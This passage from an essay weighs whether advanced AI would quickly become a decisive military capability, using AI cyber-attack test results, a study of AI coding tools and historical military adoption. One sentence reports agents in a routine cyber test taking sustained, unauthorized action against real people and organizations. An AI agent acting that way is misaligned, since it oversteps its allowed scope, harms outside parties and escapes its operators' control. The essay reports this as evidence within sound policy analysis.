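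OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was close behind. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 first succeeded in two of ten attempts at "The Last Ones", and AISI later reported three. Ten attempts are too few for a precise success rate, since six successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26 to 88 percent.

The simulation was also easier than a real attack. The models started with access to the network, no defenders were looking for them, and they paid no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. These omissions matter a great deal in a long attack. Suppose defenders had a 5 percent chance of catching the intruder at each step. The chance of escaping notice through all 32 steps would be

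0.95³² ≈ 0.19

so a model that finished 60 percent of undefended attacks would finish only about 12 percent of defended ones. But an attacker can copy software and try again. Against ten separate networks with the same defenses, it would have about a 71 percent chance of taking over at least one. A criminal may be satisfied with any of the ten, whereas a military commander usually needs a particular one at a particular time.

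In July 2026, AISI was still testing models without active defenders. The company Irregular worked with OpenAI on tests that used real systems. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges (38 percent), compared with 34 (15 percent) for GPT-5.6 Sol. These results are better evidence than results from a simulated company, but a challenge built around a real system is still easier than an attack on an organization that is defending itself.

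Defenders can use the same models as attackers. A faster attacker gains little if the defender finds and repairs its own weaknesses just as quickly. DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) describes how the British government is exploring frontier AI to protect its own networks.

An armed force would also need to control any AI system it released. In 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in a routine cyber test had taken sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. A weapon that selects its own targets could start a conflict with a country outside the war.

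These results are still the strongest evidence that better AI can quickly become a military capability, but they are weaker evidence that the capability would win a war. Lindsay observes that cyber operations have remained marginal to the fighting in Ukraine.

### More code but few more releases

Civilian programmers adopted AI earlier and more fully than almost anyone, so their work suggests what might happen in a military headquarters. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share software. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier.

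Tools that complete lines of code raised coding activity by about 40 percent. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the increase to 140 percent, and agents that work alone brought it to 180 percent. But the number of projects rose by only 50 percent and finished releases by 30 percent. Four large app stores had more new apps, but total use of new apps did not increase.

Comparing 140 with 30 percent is slightly fairer to AI than comparing 180 with 30. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* explains that agents that work alone cannot release software, so the researchers did not estimate their effect on releases. The study also could not observe most of the software that companies write for their own use, and much of the benefit may be there.

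Demirer and colleagues blame human bottlenecks. Someone still has to review the code, test the product and decide whether to release it. They estimate that AI's output and human effort are poor substitutes for each other, with an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25. At zero, more of one input could never make up for a lack of the other. A simplified version of their model with two equally important inputs is

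output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is the work that AI speeds up, H is the work that people still do, and both start at 1. If A rises to 2.8, an increase of 180 percent, output rises by only 24 percent. If A becomes unlimited, output still rises by only 26 percent. The equal weights are an illustration, and their full model has several such stages, but the reason for the small gain is the same.

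A targeting staff has similar bottlenecks. If Maven generates ten times as many suggested targets but officers take as long as before to check each one, the army cannot strike ten times as many. Commanders can remove this limit by checking less, but they risk more mistakes like the one at Minab.

### Whether AGI could do the adapting

People who expect AGI to matter quickly have a good reply to all this evidence. Unlike electricity, which could not redesign a factory or train an electrician, AGI could review the code, plan the new organization and design the equipment that the army needed. In the formula, H would rise along with A. If both reached 2.8, output would rise by 180 percent instead of 24 percent.

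The reply is especially strong against delay caused by a shortage of skills. In 1942 Britain set up a corps to maintain and repair its army's equipment, and by May 1945 it had 158,000 people. Ding and Dafoe treat the need to train such people as one of the main reasons military electrification took so long. A developer could copy a skilled AI system as many times as the available computers allowed, without waiting for people to train.

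In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner expects automated researchers to fit a century of technological progress into less than a decade, and he uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a lead of a few decades can do in battle. The example is weaker than he suggests, because Biddle found in simulations that the one-sided result also depended on Iraqi mistakes.

For AGI to bring a decisive advantage soon, five things would have to happen.

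| Step | Evidence in 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI does many individual tasks of planners, engineers and researchers | Partly demonstrated, most clearly in programming |
| AI does whole jobs, including long work with no clear answer | Not demonstrated |
| Commanders let it change how their forces work | Assumed |
| Factories and test ranges keep up with its designs | Assumed |
| Rivals fail to copy or counter the result in time | Assumed |

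OpenAI's data on its researchers' tasks supports the first step. The second step is still a forecast, given the models' failures at Epoch's office, but faster progress could demonstrate it within a few years. The second step would also follow from the arrival of AGI as defined.

The other three steps would not. The Navy captains who resisted radio had a plan for using it but disliked what it would do to their authority. An AGI could write a better doctrine in an afternoon, but officers who stood to lose their commands might still find reasons to delay adopting it. The AGI might persuade them, or a government might overrule them, but neither is certain.

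Physical work sets another limit. An AGI could design a missile quickly, but somebody would still have to make the parts, fire test missiles and train crews. Robots might eventually do much of this, once factories had built enough of them. Simulations could replace some of the tests, but Parnas's objection to SDI's software would also apply to the simulations, even if an AGI designed them.

### Where the delay could be short

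Militaries are most likely to change slowly when a gain requires officers to give up authority, many people to learn new work or factories to build new equipment. All three apply to warships, armored brigades and the headquarters that command them. Very capable AI could shorten the training and some of the planning, but an army with the best model in the world could still take years to reorganize around it.

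Change could come much sooner in cyber operations, where an attacker can start using a better model on the day it becomes available. Drone guidance could also change sooner because the task is narrow, each flight gives clear feedback, and engineers can load new software onto existing aircraft. A country in danger of losing a war is also less willing to tolerate officers who protect old habits, as Ukraine showed when it created a separate service for unmanned systems.

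Even a slow change could leave one country well ahead. If Ding and Dafoe are right, the advantage would go to the country with the most engineers able to adapt AI to thousands of military tasks, which may not be the country that builds AGI first. Their theory predicts that this lead would grow over many years, whereas people who claim AGI would give a decisive advantage usually assume the lead would appear before rivals could respond.

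Faster software development would not remove every physical limit. An AGI might improve a guidance program overnight and send it to every drone an army owned. Each drone would be more dangerous, but the army would still have only as many drones as its factories had built.
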